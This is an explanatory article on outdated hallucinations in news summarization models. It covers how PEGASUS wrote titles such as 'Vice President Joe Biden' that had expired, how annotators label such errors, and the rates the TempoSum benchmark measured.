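# Outdated hallucinations in abstractive summarization

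## What is an outdated hallucination?

An outdated hallucination occurs when a language model summarizes a news article and includes a claim that used to be true but no longer is, and that the article does not support. The best-studied cases concern politicians who have changed office.

Outdated hallucinations arise in abstractive summarization, where the model writes the summary in new words. An extractive program instead copies whole sentences from the source article. It can leave things out or put them in a misleading order, but it cannot add facts from elsewhere.

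Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, illustrate the problem with the summaries one model, PEGASUS, wrote of two CNN articles about Joe Biden. In the first article, from 2015, Vice President Biden is about to visit Des Moines to speak on economic policy. The summary correctly began "Vice President Joe Biden will travel to Iowa next week". The second article, from 2021, is about President Biden's efforts to speed up coronavirus vaccination. PEGASUS wrote "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders to speed up vaccine distribution", although the article mentions only the executive orders and not Biden's old title.

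### Reading or remembering

The model could have produced Biden's title in the 2015 summary in two ways. It could have taken the title from the article, or it could have ignored the article on this point and used the title that usually appeared next to Biden's name in the training text. Both processes give the same title for a 2015 article, so even a thousand more correct summaries of articles from the same years would not show which one the model used. For a 2021 article, taking the title from the source gives "President", while using the title from the training text gives "Vice President". Cheang and colleagues point out that the usual training text of the time stopped by 2019, so PEGASUS could only get "President Joe Biden" from the article.

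*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which a model stores in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from contextual knowledge, which it gets from a passage at the time of use. It defines a knowledge conflict as a case where the passage contradicts what the model has learned. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) uses the narrower term context-memory conflict to exclude conflicts between two documents in the same prompt and inconsistencies within the model's stored knowledge. Context-memory conflicts commonly arise when facts change after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends.

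A knowledge conflict does not necessarily lead to an error. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites some studies in which models rely too heavily on memory and others in which they mostly follow the documents. In another study it cites, models followed a coherent text when it was the only evidence but stuck with memory when the prompt contained evidence on both sides.

The effect also seems to depend on the task. Sun and colleagues kept the underlying facts the same and varied what the model had to do with them. Contradicting the model's knowledge did little harm when it only had to copy out a sentence, but clear harm when it had to answer from the passage by paraphrase or inference, even if it was told to ignore what it already knew. On the second task, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, lost about 31 points of accuracy when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted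 its knowledge. That number does not carry over to outdated hallucinations in summaries, because the model was answering questions and a change of president is not implausible. But abstractive summarization is paraphrase almost by definition, so it is more like the task where contradictions did clear harm.

### How a summarizer of that period was made

*PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model of the same name, a Transformer (the neural network design that later language models also use) with 568 million weights. The model matched or beat the best scores at the time on twelve summarization datasets, and Cheang and colleagues still treated it as the state of the art in 2023.

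Its training had the usual two stages. The first, pre-training, needed a very large body of text but no summaries. Zhang and colleagues removed some of the most important sentences from each document and trained the model to write them from what was left. They estimated a sentence's importance by the number of words it shares with the rest of the document. They tried two collections of text: C4, with 350 million web pages, and HugeNews, with 1.5 billion news and news-like articles from 2013 to 2019.

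Training a model to predict missing sentences could store facts in its weights. A missing sentence from a 2014 article about Biden may well contain the words "Vice President", and a model that has learned to link the title to his name will predict the sentence better than one that has not.

The second stage, fine-tuning, used articles paired with human-written summaries, known as reference summaries. Training raised the probability that the model assigned to each word of the reference. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) note in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to the source. If the reference contains a detail that the article lacks, training still rewards the model for producing it.

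The finished model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a piece of a word). For a source D and a summary of n words y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole summary is a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | D) = p(y₁ | D) × p(y₂ | y₁, D) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, D)

Beam search keeps several promising partial summaries at each step and selects a complete summary with a high overall score. At every step, the model's weights turn the source D and the earlier words into probabilities for the next word. No term in the product shows whether a word came from the source or from what the model learned in training. For the 2021 error to occur, it is roughly enough that "Vice" is more probable than "President" at the start of the sentence.

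### The two news datasets

Most of the fine-tuning discussed here used one of two datasets. One is XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017 and introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* BBC articles often open with a one-sentence summary, which XSum uses as the reference summary, with the rest of the article as the source. This makes the summaries hard to produce by copying (*To Point or Not to Point*, 2021). About 36% of the words and about 83% of the two-word sequences in the reference summaries don't appear in the source.

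Removing the opening sentence sometimes removes a fact that the article never repeats. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, the reference summary of a story about the London mayoral election includes the year, 2016, but the source does not. A model trained on many such pairs learns to add details that the source lacks. The XSum version of PEGASUS produced the other notable example in Cheang and colleagues' study. A BBC article from 2020 refers to "the prime minister" and, separately, to Boris Johnson, but the summary has "Prime Minister David Cameron", who had left office in 2016. The office is right and the person is out of date, the reverse of the Biden case.

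The second dataset, CNN/DailyMail, began as a reading comprehension test. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 CNN articles from April 2007 to April 2015 and 220,000 Daily Mail articles from June 2010 to April 2015. Both publishers attach bullet points that sum up each article, and these later became the reference summaries. As Hermann and colleagues stressed, the bullet points do not simply copy sentences, but they stay much closer to the article than XSum's summaries do. Only about 17% of their words do not appear in the article, and Narayan and colleagues found that an article's first three or four sentences made a strong summary by the standard word-overlap score. The PEGASUS model in the Biden example was fine-tuned on this dataset, and Biden was vice president for most of the years it covers.

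Hermann and colleagues had already faced the problem of telling whether a model reads an article or relies on what it remembers. Their test blanked out a name or term in a bullet point and asked a model to fill it in from the article. But a simple word-frequency model could complete "Could Saccharin help beat X?" with "cancer" without seeing the article, because "cancer" is the word that usually follows "help beat" in the Daily Mail. To prevent this, they replaced the names with arbitrary markers such as "ent212" and reshuffled the markers each time an example came up, so a model could answer only by reading the article.

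Some early summarizers trained on text with markers such as ent212 in place of names. *Get To The Point* (2017) went back to the original text, and Zhang and colleagues used that version for PEGASUS. This was reasonable, since readers need real names in a summary, but it also meant that a model could again get a name right from memory rather than from the article.

The standard test articles could not reveal outdated hallucinations because they were too close in time to the training text. Narayan and colleagues split XSum at random, so its test and training articles come from the same years. Hermann and colleagues split theirs by date, but the test articles are from April 2015 and the training articles run to about two months earlier. The training text in HugeNews runs to 2019. To create a real time gap, Cheang and colleagues built TempoSum, a benchmark that includes articles from 2020 to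 2022 about offices whose holders had changed.

### Faithful and factual

In abstractive summarization, a hallucination is content in a summary that the source does not support. A summary with no hallucinations is faithful. A summary is factual if it is true of the world at the time the source appeared, whether or not the source contains the information. The 2021 Biden article can illustrate all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful and factual or not, though one requires a hypothetical example.

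| | Factual (true in 2021) | Not factual (false in 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** (the article supports it) | "President Joe Biden has signed executive orders" | "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders", if the article itself had made that slip |
| **Unfaithful** (the article does not support it) | "US President Joe Biden has signed executive orders", since the article does not name the country | "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders", given the article as it really was |

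The "US" example, from Cheang and colleagues, counts as a hallucination only under a strict definition. Maynez and colleagues exclude anything a reader can infer from the document, and most readers could infer the country.

The bottom right cell also includes claims that were never true, such as a claim that Biden was the mayor of Des Moines, so the definition needs a condition about the past. A claim in a summary of a source published at time t is an outdated hallucination if the source does not support it, it is false at t, and it was true at some time before t. Cheang and colleagues had human annotators check this against Wikipedia, and classed claims that matched no period separately as non-verifiable.

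"Claim" here means something smaller than a sentence. The part of the 2021 summary that gives Biden's title was once true, but the summary as a whole never was, because no vice president signed those executive orders.

The definition also doesn't specify how the error arises. If an article about President Biden also mentions Vice President Kamala Harris, a model could call Biden vice president because it confused the two, without drawing on any text from 2015. The summary would look the same either way. Maynez and colleagues call errors that misuse material from the source intrinsic, and errors that add material from outside it extrinsic. Under the usual explanation, outdated hallucinations are extrinsic.

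Researchers disagree about whether unfaithful but factual content is a fault. Maynez and colleagues, who note this lack of consensus, would accept additions that are true and improve the summary. They argue that people draw on background knowledge when they summarize, and that a good sports report benefits from it. In their own sample, though, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Outdated hallucinations make such additions harder to accept, because the stored knowledge that lets a model correctly add "2016" to one summary may lead it to add an outdated "Vice President" to another. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell whether an addition is correct or outdated.

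### Old news by other routes

A summary can also contain stale facts when the model has summarized its source correctly. If a model summarizes the 2015 article today, it should still write "Vice President Joe Biden". A reader who takes the summary for current news will be misled, but printing the article's date solves this. "Factual" therefore refers to the time of publication, not the time of reading.

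Assistants that search the web can also give outdated answers because they find an old page. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked how four assistants answered questions about the news. When asked whether to worry about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot replied that "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Better search would have prevented this error, but it would not have helped PEGASUS, which was given the right article.

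Another answer in the same study is much closer to the Biden case. In May 2025, Google's Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as something that might still happen, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Some answers are harder to classify. Asked that same month who the pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle that did not contain the claim. The name could have come from the model's weights or from an old page it did not cite.

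## How do human annotators decide that an error is outdated?

Annotators call a phrase in a summary outdated if they establish that the source does not support it, that it was false when the source appeared, and that it had been true earlier. Maynez and colleagues developed a procedure for the first two judgments in 2020, and Cheang and colleagues later added the third.

### Marking unsupported words

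Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from the XSum test set, each with four model-written summaries and the BBC's own reference summary. Three trained annotators read every summary beside its article and marked any unsupported words as intrinsic (misrepresenting information in the article) or extrinsic (adding information that isn't in it).

One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't suggest that Khan had held it. Another model wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic, because the name "Nigel" doesn't appear in the article.

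In a second round, three annotators judged whether each model summary with a hallucination was nevertheless true. They could use the article, Wikipedia and Google. A summary counted as false if it contradicted its article, and as true only if the annotators found evidence for everything in it. The table gives the results as percentages of the 500 summaries from each system.

| System | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
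|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (older recurrent network that can copy words) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7 | 71.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S (Transformer without pre-training) | 19.1 | 68.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S (Transformer with pre-training) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| BBC reference summaries | 7.4 | 73.1 | 23.1 | not checked |

In these figures, a summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked the same word. About 77% of the model summaries met that standard. But 1,869 of the 2,000, or 93%, went on to the second round, apparently because a mark from one annotator was enough to qualify.

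TranS2S and BertS2S differ mainly in that BertS2S was pre-trained, so comparing them gives a fair idea of the effect of pre-training. A larger share of BertS2S's summaries were faithful (26.9% against 20.7%), and a larger share were unfaithful but true (7.8% against 4.6%). Maynez and colleagues concluded that pre-training improves both faithfulness and factuality. However, XSum was split at random, so an office-holder whom a model remembered from fine-tuning was likely to be still in office when a test article was written. The result therefore does not cover facts that have become outdated.

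The scheme has no label for expired facts either. An annotator using it would have marked the 2021 summary about "Vice President Joe Biden" as "not factual", the same label as for a summary about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who never existed. Because the label applies to the whole summary, it can also hide correct additions. The "Zac Goldwin" summary correctly dated the election to 2016, which the article did not mention, but the invented name made the whole summary "not factual".

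### One label per entity

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, avoided this problem by separately labeling each entity, such as a person, place, date or number. Two of them and three graduate students checked 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles (BART is another pre-trained model). If the article supported an entity, they labeled it non-hallucinated. Otherwise they searched Wikipedia or Google and labeled it a factual or a non-factual hallucination. Entities they could neither confirm nor refute counted as non-factual.

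They found 1,921 non-hallucinated entities, 441 factual hallucinations and 421 non-factual ones. They discarded another 55 as intrinsic hallucinations. In one of these, the summary gave Swansea as the site of a collapsed power station, but the article gave it as a victim's home town.

About half of the hallucinated entities in Cao and colleagues' sample were true, whereas more than 90% of the hallucinations in Maynez and colleagues' sample were wrong. The two figures are not directly comparable because Maynez and colleagues counted a whole summary as false if it contained one false name, while Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately. The summaries also came from different models.

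Annotators would still label an outdated name as a non-factual hallucination. They would give "Prime Minister David Cameron" in a summary of a 2020 article the same label as one of Cao and colleagues' real examples, a made-up "Waverley cafe" as the scene of a siege in Sydney. They might not label an outdated title at all, since "Vice President" is not clearly a person, place, date or number.

### The TempoSum protocol

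Cheang and colleagues kept the check against the source and the search for outside evidence, but tied the search to a date. Their instructions have four steps:

1. Read the article and the summary carefully.
2. Check whether the article directly entails everything in the summary. If it does, mark the summary as faithful and stop.
3. Look up each unsupported entity in Wikipedia. If it agrees with the state of the world when the article was published, mark it as factual. If it agrees only with an earlier state, mark it as outdated. If it agrees with no period, mark it as non-verifiable.
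4. If the summary makes no sense or is ungrammatical, mark it as non-verifiable.

Wikipedia suits this purpose because TempoSum focuses on politicians, whose pages usually list their offices with dates. The "non-verifiable" label covers claims that nobody could check, as well as bad grammar and claims that were never true.

The next table applies the steps to five summaries of the 2021 CNN article, in which President Biden signs executive orders to speed up vaccination. PEGASUS generated the second summary, and the others are hypothetical.

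| Summary | Deciding step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "President Joe Biden has signed executive orders" | 2 | Faithful |
| "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders to speed up vaccine distribution" | 3 | Outdated |
| "Former vice president Joe Biden has signed executive orders" | 3 | Factual |
| "Joe Biden, a Democrat, has signed executive orders" | 3 | Factual |
| "Vice President Joe Biden orders has the vaccine signed speed" | 3 and 4 | Outdated and non-verifiable |

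"Former vice president" was an odd but accurate description of Joe Biden when he was president in 2021. An annotator who looks up only "vice president" will find that he held that office from 2009 to 2017 and may mark the phrase as outdated. That would be wrong, because "former" means he had already left the office by 2021.

Biden was a Democrat in both 2015 and 2021. Cheang and colleagues define an outdated hallucination as one that agrees with world knowledge from before the article, so read literally, the definition also covers "a Democrat". Only the order of the checks in step 3 prevents this mistake. An annotator first tests the claim against what was true at the publication date and looks further back only if it fails. The label also doesn't show where the model learned "a Democrat". It may have come from text written in 2012, but the annotator can't tell and doesn't need to know to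 choose a label.

The garbled sentence contains an outdated title and is ungrammatical. The instructions do not specify whether the label from step 4 replaces the label from step 3 or is added to it. This could distort a comparison between a fluent model and one that makes more grammar errors, since annotators might label some of the second model's outdated titles only as grammar errors.

### Contradiction, memory and coincidence

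The "Vice President" summary is also hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues distinguish the two by where the material came from, and an annotator who sees only the finished text has to guess this.

Later definitions remove the guess, but they conflict. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls an unwanted hallucination intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, which makes "Vice President" intrinsic wherever the model got it. *HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues, 2025) judges extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains the scheme, a response is an intrinsic hallucination if the model's input does not support it, and an extrinsic one if the pre-training text does not. "Vice President Joe Biden" would then be intrinsic, and it could not be extrinsic because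 plenty of text from before 2017 supports it. A count of "extrinsic hallucinations" may therefore include outdated facts under one definition and exclude all of them under another.

TempoSum's labels avoid the question by recording only whether a claim matches the past. That makes them easier to apply, but a match can be a coincidence. The summary that named David Cameron as prime minister in 2020 also stated that coronavirus "has killed 136 people in the UK". In the article, 136 deaths appear beside 18,950 new cases and are evidently a daily figure, since the UK's total was by then in the tens of thousands. Cheang and colleagues mark only Cameron's name as an error in this summary. Under a literal reading of step 3, though, the death toll is also outdated, because the total had stood near 136 in March 2020. PEGASUS cannot have learned this total in training, because its training text ended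 before the pandemic. The error probably came from misreading the article. Running totals are prone to such false matches because they pass through smaller numbers as they rise, while a past office-holder's name is much less likely to appear by accident.

### How far the annotators agreed

Four of the paper's authors labeled the samples for TempoSum. They randomly drew 150 articles from each of the four test sets (older and future articles from the BBC and CNN), and two of them labeled each sample. Their labels matched as follows.

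| | Older articles | Future articles |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 68% | 72% |
| CNN | 76% | 85% |

Raw agreement like this looks better than it is, because two people who choose labels without reading anything will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

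The BBC labels could be more reliable than the CNN labels even though annotators agreed on them less often, because kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each annotator calls 90% of the summaries faithful, about the share that PEGASUS achieved on the future CNN articles, and gives the rest a single other label, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17. If the labels are instead 40% faithful, 40% outdated and 20% non-verifiable, chance agreement falls to 0.36, and an observed agreement of 72% gives a kappa of about 0.56.

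Cheang and colleagues give no kappa, so the true values are unknown. The other two studies report Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. Maynez and colleagues' annotators reached 0.67 to 0.73 when they classified individual words as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, and about 0.9 when they judged whether a summary was factual. Cao and colleagues report 0.81 for entities. People evidently find it harder to decide whether an article supports a phrase than to look up whether the phrase is true, and the TempoSum annotators had to do both.

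The paper also does not explain how the annotators settled their disagreements, but Cheang and colleagues seem to have left out the samples on which the two annotators differed. Every published rate corresponds to a whole number of summaries out of 103, 108, 114 or 127, and these totals are within a percentage point of 68%, 72%, 76% and 85% of 150. If they did leave those samples out, their rates describe the clearer cases and may exclude difficult ones like "former vice president".

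The same totals fit all four models in the study, so a "sample" may have been an article and all its summaries, with a single mismatch excluding the whole set. If so, the annotators agreed on individual summaries more often than the table suggests, which would partly offset the correction for chance.

Annotators from outside the project would have helped, because the authors knew what kind of error they were looking for and could tell from an article's publication date where to expect it. Step 3 leaves little room for bias when an office has recorded dates, but whether an article "directly entails" a title is more open to judgment.

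Annotators can also overlook small errors in a mostly correct text. The usual rule is that a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people follow this rule when they give one label to a whole summary. Five language models judged each sentence separately, and the paper compared the human labels with the lowest sentence score (the strict rule) and with the average score. The average fitted the human labels better for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. All five models objected to some sentence in only 2% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries that people had called faithful, compared with 40% on the worst benchmark. A reviewer confirmed 10 of the 13 CNN/DailyMail sentences that the models had flagged.

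XSum summaries are one sentence long, so annotators cannot average over several sentences. But Zhang, Feng and Zhou found the same tendency within single sentences, which people accepted even though one part lacked support. A wrong title is this kind of error, since it affects only a word or two of an otherwise correct sentence. If the bias affected TempoSum at all, it probably made the error counts too low.

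### Are true additions errors?

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that is not in the document, so they give annotators different rules. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) uses a strict labeling prompt, under which a summary is false if it contains any information not found in the document, and the labeler must disregard outside context. Bao and colleagues define hallucination the same way. In their extreme example, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary stating that water is odorless is a hallucination even though it is true. A strict rule is simple to apply because annotators do not have to consult an encyclopedia or know the publication date, and users of the summary learn only what was in the document.

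Cao and colleagues, by contrast, argue that information missing from the article can improve a summary. In their example, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct and told readers why his opinion mattered. An editor might well have added the same words. Maynez and colleagues note that the BBC's journalists routinely added such information, which is why 73% of their reference summaries contain extrinsic hallucinations.

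Bao and colleagues tried to accommodate both sides by adding labels. A hallucination is "benign" if the source does not support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so that a reader would accept or welcome it. It is "questionable" if people may reasonably disagree about it, and "unwanted" otherwise. Model rankings depend on which labels are counted. Among ten models from 2024, tested on passages selected for difficulty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted and tied for seventh when all hallucinations did, because the worst hallucination in about a fifth of its summaries was benign.

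The extra labels made the annotations less reliable. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.75 for summaries labeled either consistent or unwanted, but 0.58 with questionable summaries as a third class. Both figures describe agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, although most of the annotators were specialists in hallucination detection.

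Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, considered the "benign" and "questionable" labels too vague and replaced them with a logical test. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if the document alone does not imply it but the document and external knowledge of the world together do. For example, a summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles, while the article mentions only green jackets. An annotator needs to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, and must cite a web page that confirms it. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences in their dataset were Out-Dependent. Annotators use the label to mark that a sentence needs outside knowledge, without deciding whether that is acceptable.

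This solution works less well for facts that change. Ding and colleagues assume that D and E do not contradict each other, and they give E no date. If E means the world in 2021, the "Vice President" summary contradicts the document. But their annotators searched the web in 2025 for facts about articles that were often years older, and the definition allows them to accept a claim that became true only after the article appeared. In a similar case from their paper, a summary states that a chemical plant's last explosion was in July 2013, while the article mentions an explosion in that month without calling it the most recent. Whether "last" is correct depends on the date used as the reference point.

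TempoSum's "outdated" label accounts for the date, which was missing from the dispute over added facts. Suppose a model has learned to always put "European Commission President" before Juncker's name. Juncker left that office at the end of November 2019. Under the strict rule, the addition is an error in summaries of both a 2015 article and a 2020 article. Under Cao and colleagues' scheme, it is factual in 2015 but non-factual in 2020, the same category as names the model invented. Neither result shows that the model did the same thing both times, but TempoSum's labels do, because they mark the addition as factual in 2015 and outdated in 2020.

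This weakens the case for tolerance, but only for some additions. In another of Cao and colleagues' examples, an article reports that a dog walker found an injured chameleon at Marl Park, and the summary adds that the park is in Cardiff. That addition will still be true in ten years, but a title like Juncker's becomes outdated when someone else is appointed. A tolerant annotator could reasonably accept additions that will stay true and treat those that are true only for now as a warning, because a model that supplies them today will probably supply outdated ones later.

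### How newsrooms classify the error

Journalists who test AI assistants also need to classify outdated facts, but they start from a question about the news rather than a single article. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanies the EBU and BBC study of four assistants, lists eight ways in which an answer can be inaccurate. "Lack of fidelity to sources" means that an answer misrepresents a source it cites. "Out-of-date information or statement" means that an answer contains something that may once have been true but no longer is. The toolkit keeps these two categories separate, although its categories can overlap.

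Asked what NATO does, Microsoft's Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This matched the 2023 story it cited from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but it was out of date because Sweden had joined in 2024. Google's Gemini made a different kind of error when it answered that US tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking, so the answer misrepresented its source but was not out of date.

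An outdated hallucination in TempoSum's sense has both faults. The toolkit's closest example is from May 2025, when ChatGPT told the Swedish-language service of the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was pope. According to the toolkit, the source ChatGPT cited had the correct information. The toolkit lists this example under out-of-date information, so a count of that category would mix cases like this with cases like Copilot's, where the assistant relayed an old article correctly.

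The two schemes also check claims against the facts on different dates. TempoSum uses the day the article appeared, and the toolkit uses the day the assistant answered. Copilot's sentence about Sweden would pass TempoSum's test as a summary of the 2023 article, but it fails the toolkit's test because Copilot answered in 2025.

The toolkit puts some outdated answers in categories other than the out-of-date one. It lists Gemini's treatment of Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility under "inaccurate representation of chronology", along with answers that put events in the wrong order. It has a separate category, under sourcing, for citations of old pages, such as the 2006 article about a bird flu vaccine. To estimate how often assistants rely on old knowledge instead of a current source, a researcher would have to search several categories for answers that cite a correct, up-to-date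 page and contradict it.

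## How often did summarizers trained on older news report superseded facts?

About 40% of PEGASUS's summaries of BBC articles from 2020 to 2022 contained an outdated hallucination, compared with about 4% of its summaries of CNN articles from the same years. Cheang and colleagues measured both rates on TempoSum. They looked for stories about politicians and offices that had changed instead of sampling the news at random, so the rates apply only to stories like these.

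### Building TempoSum

Cheang and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Joe Biden, position held, Vice President of the United States). They limited themselves to two relations, "position held" and "position held by", because politicians appear in so many news stories and change office so often. The rest of the work had five steps:

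1. They searched for every combination of subject and relation whose object had changed after 2019. Biden's position changed to President of the United States in 2021, so (Joe Biden, position held) qualified.
2. They counted every triple with that subject and relation as an evolving fact. This covers old values as well as new ones, so Biden's vice presidency and his presidency are both evolving facts.
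3. They collected BBC and CNN articles from the Internet Archive that met two conditions. The article had to contain both the subject and the object of at least one evolving fact, and its reference summary had to contain at least one of the two.
4. They removed articles that were already in the training sets of XSum or CNN/DailyMail.
5. They put articles published after 2019 in a future test set and the rest in a test set of older articles, which they call "in-distribution".

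| | Older articles | Future articles |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 6,254 (2010–2017) | 2,260 (2020–2022) |
| CNN | 970 (2012–2015) | 3,250 (2020–2022) |

The older articles come from the years that XSum and CNN/DailyMail cover, so TempoSum has no BBC articles from 2018 or 2019 and no CNN articles from 2016 to 2019. Cheang and colleagues left out the Daily Mail because of its reported low credibility.

The condition on the reference summary makes TempoSum a demanding test. A summarizer will probably leave Biden out if he appears only in an article's last paragraph, and then it can't get his title wrong. But if the reference summary mentions him, a good summary probably has to as well.

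### Real changes or swapped names

Two years earlier, Longpre and colleagues had created knowledge conflicts for question answering by taking questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number and replacing that answer everywhere in the passage. In one passage, about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

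They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If pₒ is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share for which it gives the substitute, their memorization ratio is

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

The ratio excludes any third answer. The model was T5, a Transformer that takes text as input and produces text as output. It returned the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a general question set, and up to 75% of the time after training on NewsQA, which uses news articles.

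The memorization ratio was much higher when the answer had occurred in training. For the model trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, but only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. On the familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% with 60 million weights to at least 50% with 11 billion. Training on passages that often lacked the answer raised it as well. A different kind of model, which could only select words from the passage, almost never returned the old answer, though it picked some third answer at least 15% of the time. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

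Swapping names lets researchers choose exactly which fact conflicts and test any topic without waiting for an election. But the edited text can stop making sense. In one altered passage, New Amsterdam defeats the Bay of Pigs invasion. People who graded a sample judged 84% of the ordinary swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. A model that rejects an altered passage may be reacting to its implausibility. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number with a name, the model gave the original number at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

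TempoSum avoids this problem because journalists wrote its articles about real events, but real articles often mention the old fact too. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared the answers that several language models gave from memory with the web pages the questions came from. The answer from memory appeared on 23% to 33% of the pages. Wikipedia's article on the US presidency, for instance, contained "Donald Trump" seven times while Biden was in office. If a model gives an old name when summarizing such a page, the name may have come from its training data or from the wrong sentence on the page. Longpre and colleagues can rule out the second explanation because they removed the old answer from the passage, but Cheang and colleagues cannot always rule it out.

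### What PEGASUS wrote

The table shows the results for PEGASUS on future articles. Cheang and colleagues published the percentages. The counts are inferred from those percentages, and the intervals are calculated from the counts.

| Articles and error | Published rate | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, outdated | 39.81% | 43 of 108 | 31–49% |
| BBC, non-verifiable | 24.07% | 26 of 108 | 17–33% |
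| BBC, any hallucination | 61.11% | 66 of 108 | 52–70% |
| CNN, outdated | 3.94% | 5 of 127 | 2–9% |
| CNN, non-verifiable | 4.72% | 6 of 127 | 2–10% |
| CNN, any hallucination | 10.24% | 13 of 127 | 6–17% |

The rates seem to cover only the articles on which both annotators agreed, 108 of 150 for the BBC and 127 of 150 for CNN. For each publisher, no other total up to 150 fits all three rates.

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook one when a count is as small as 5 of 127. For an observed share p out of n summaries, with z = 1.96, the limits are

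[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

They account for chance in which articles were sampled, but not for the articles missing from the totals, 42 for the BBC and 23 for CNN. The BBC rate would be 29% if none of the missing summaries had an outdated hallucination and 57% if all of them did. For CNN, the range is 3% to 19%. The BBC rate would therefore be higher than CNN's however the annotators' disagreements were resolved.

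The higher rate for BBC articles is striking because their summaries are usually one sentence long, while CNN summaries usually run to several, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. But the two rates come from different versions of PEGASUS, one fine-tuned on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail, so they do not show that BBC articles are harder to summarize accurately.

A summary could receive more than one label. On the BBC articles, the 43 outdated and 26 non-verifiable summaries add up to 69, three more than the 66 with any hallucination, so at least three summaries had both faults. On the CNN articles, the sum is 11, two fewer than the total of 13, so at least two summaries contained only factual hallucinations. The "any hallucination" total counts all unfaithful summaries, including some that would not mislead anyone.

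PEGASUS wrote non-verifiable hallucinations in 21.36% of its summaries of older BBC articles (22 of 103), close to the 24.07% for future articles, so it seems to have invented things about as often whether the news was old or new. On the older CNN articles, 7.89% of its summaries (9 of 114) had a hallucination. The rate for non-verifiable hallucinations was also 7.89%, so all nine summaries must have had a non-verifiable hallucination, and none had an outdated one unless some summaries had two labels. The overall rate on CNN rose to 10.24% for future articles, but the increase is small enough to be due to chance.

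### A rate for selected articles

A person who reads BBC summaries by PEGASUS would not find an outdated fact in 40% of them. Most news stories could never have entered TempoSum, because they do not mention a politician whose office changed. Suppose that a share q of all BBC articles meets the two conditions, and that PEGASUS writes outdated hallucinations at a rate r in the others. The rate for BBC news as a whole would be

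q × 39.81% + (1 − q) × r

If q were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the selected articles would contribute 2 percentage points. The second term is unknown but probably not zero, because football clubs change managers, companies change chief executives, and populations grow. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly facts about politicians, and only in news.

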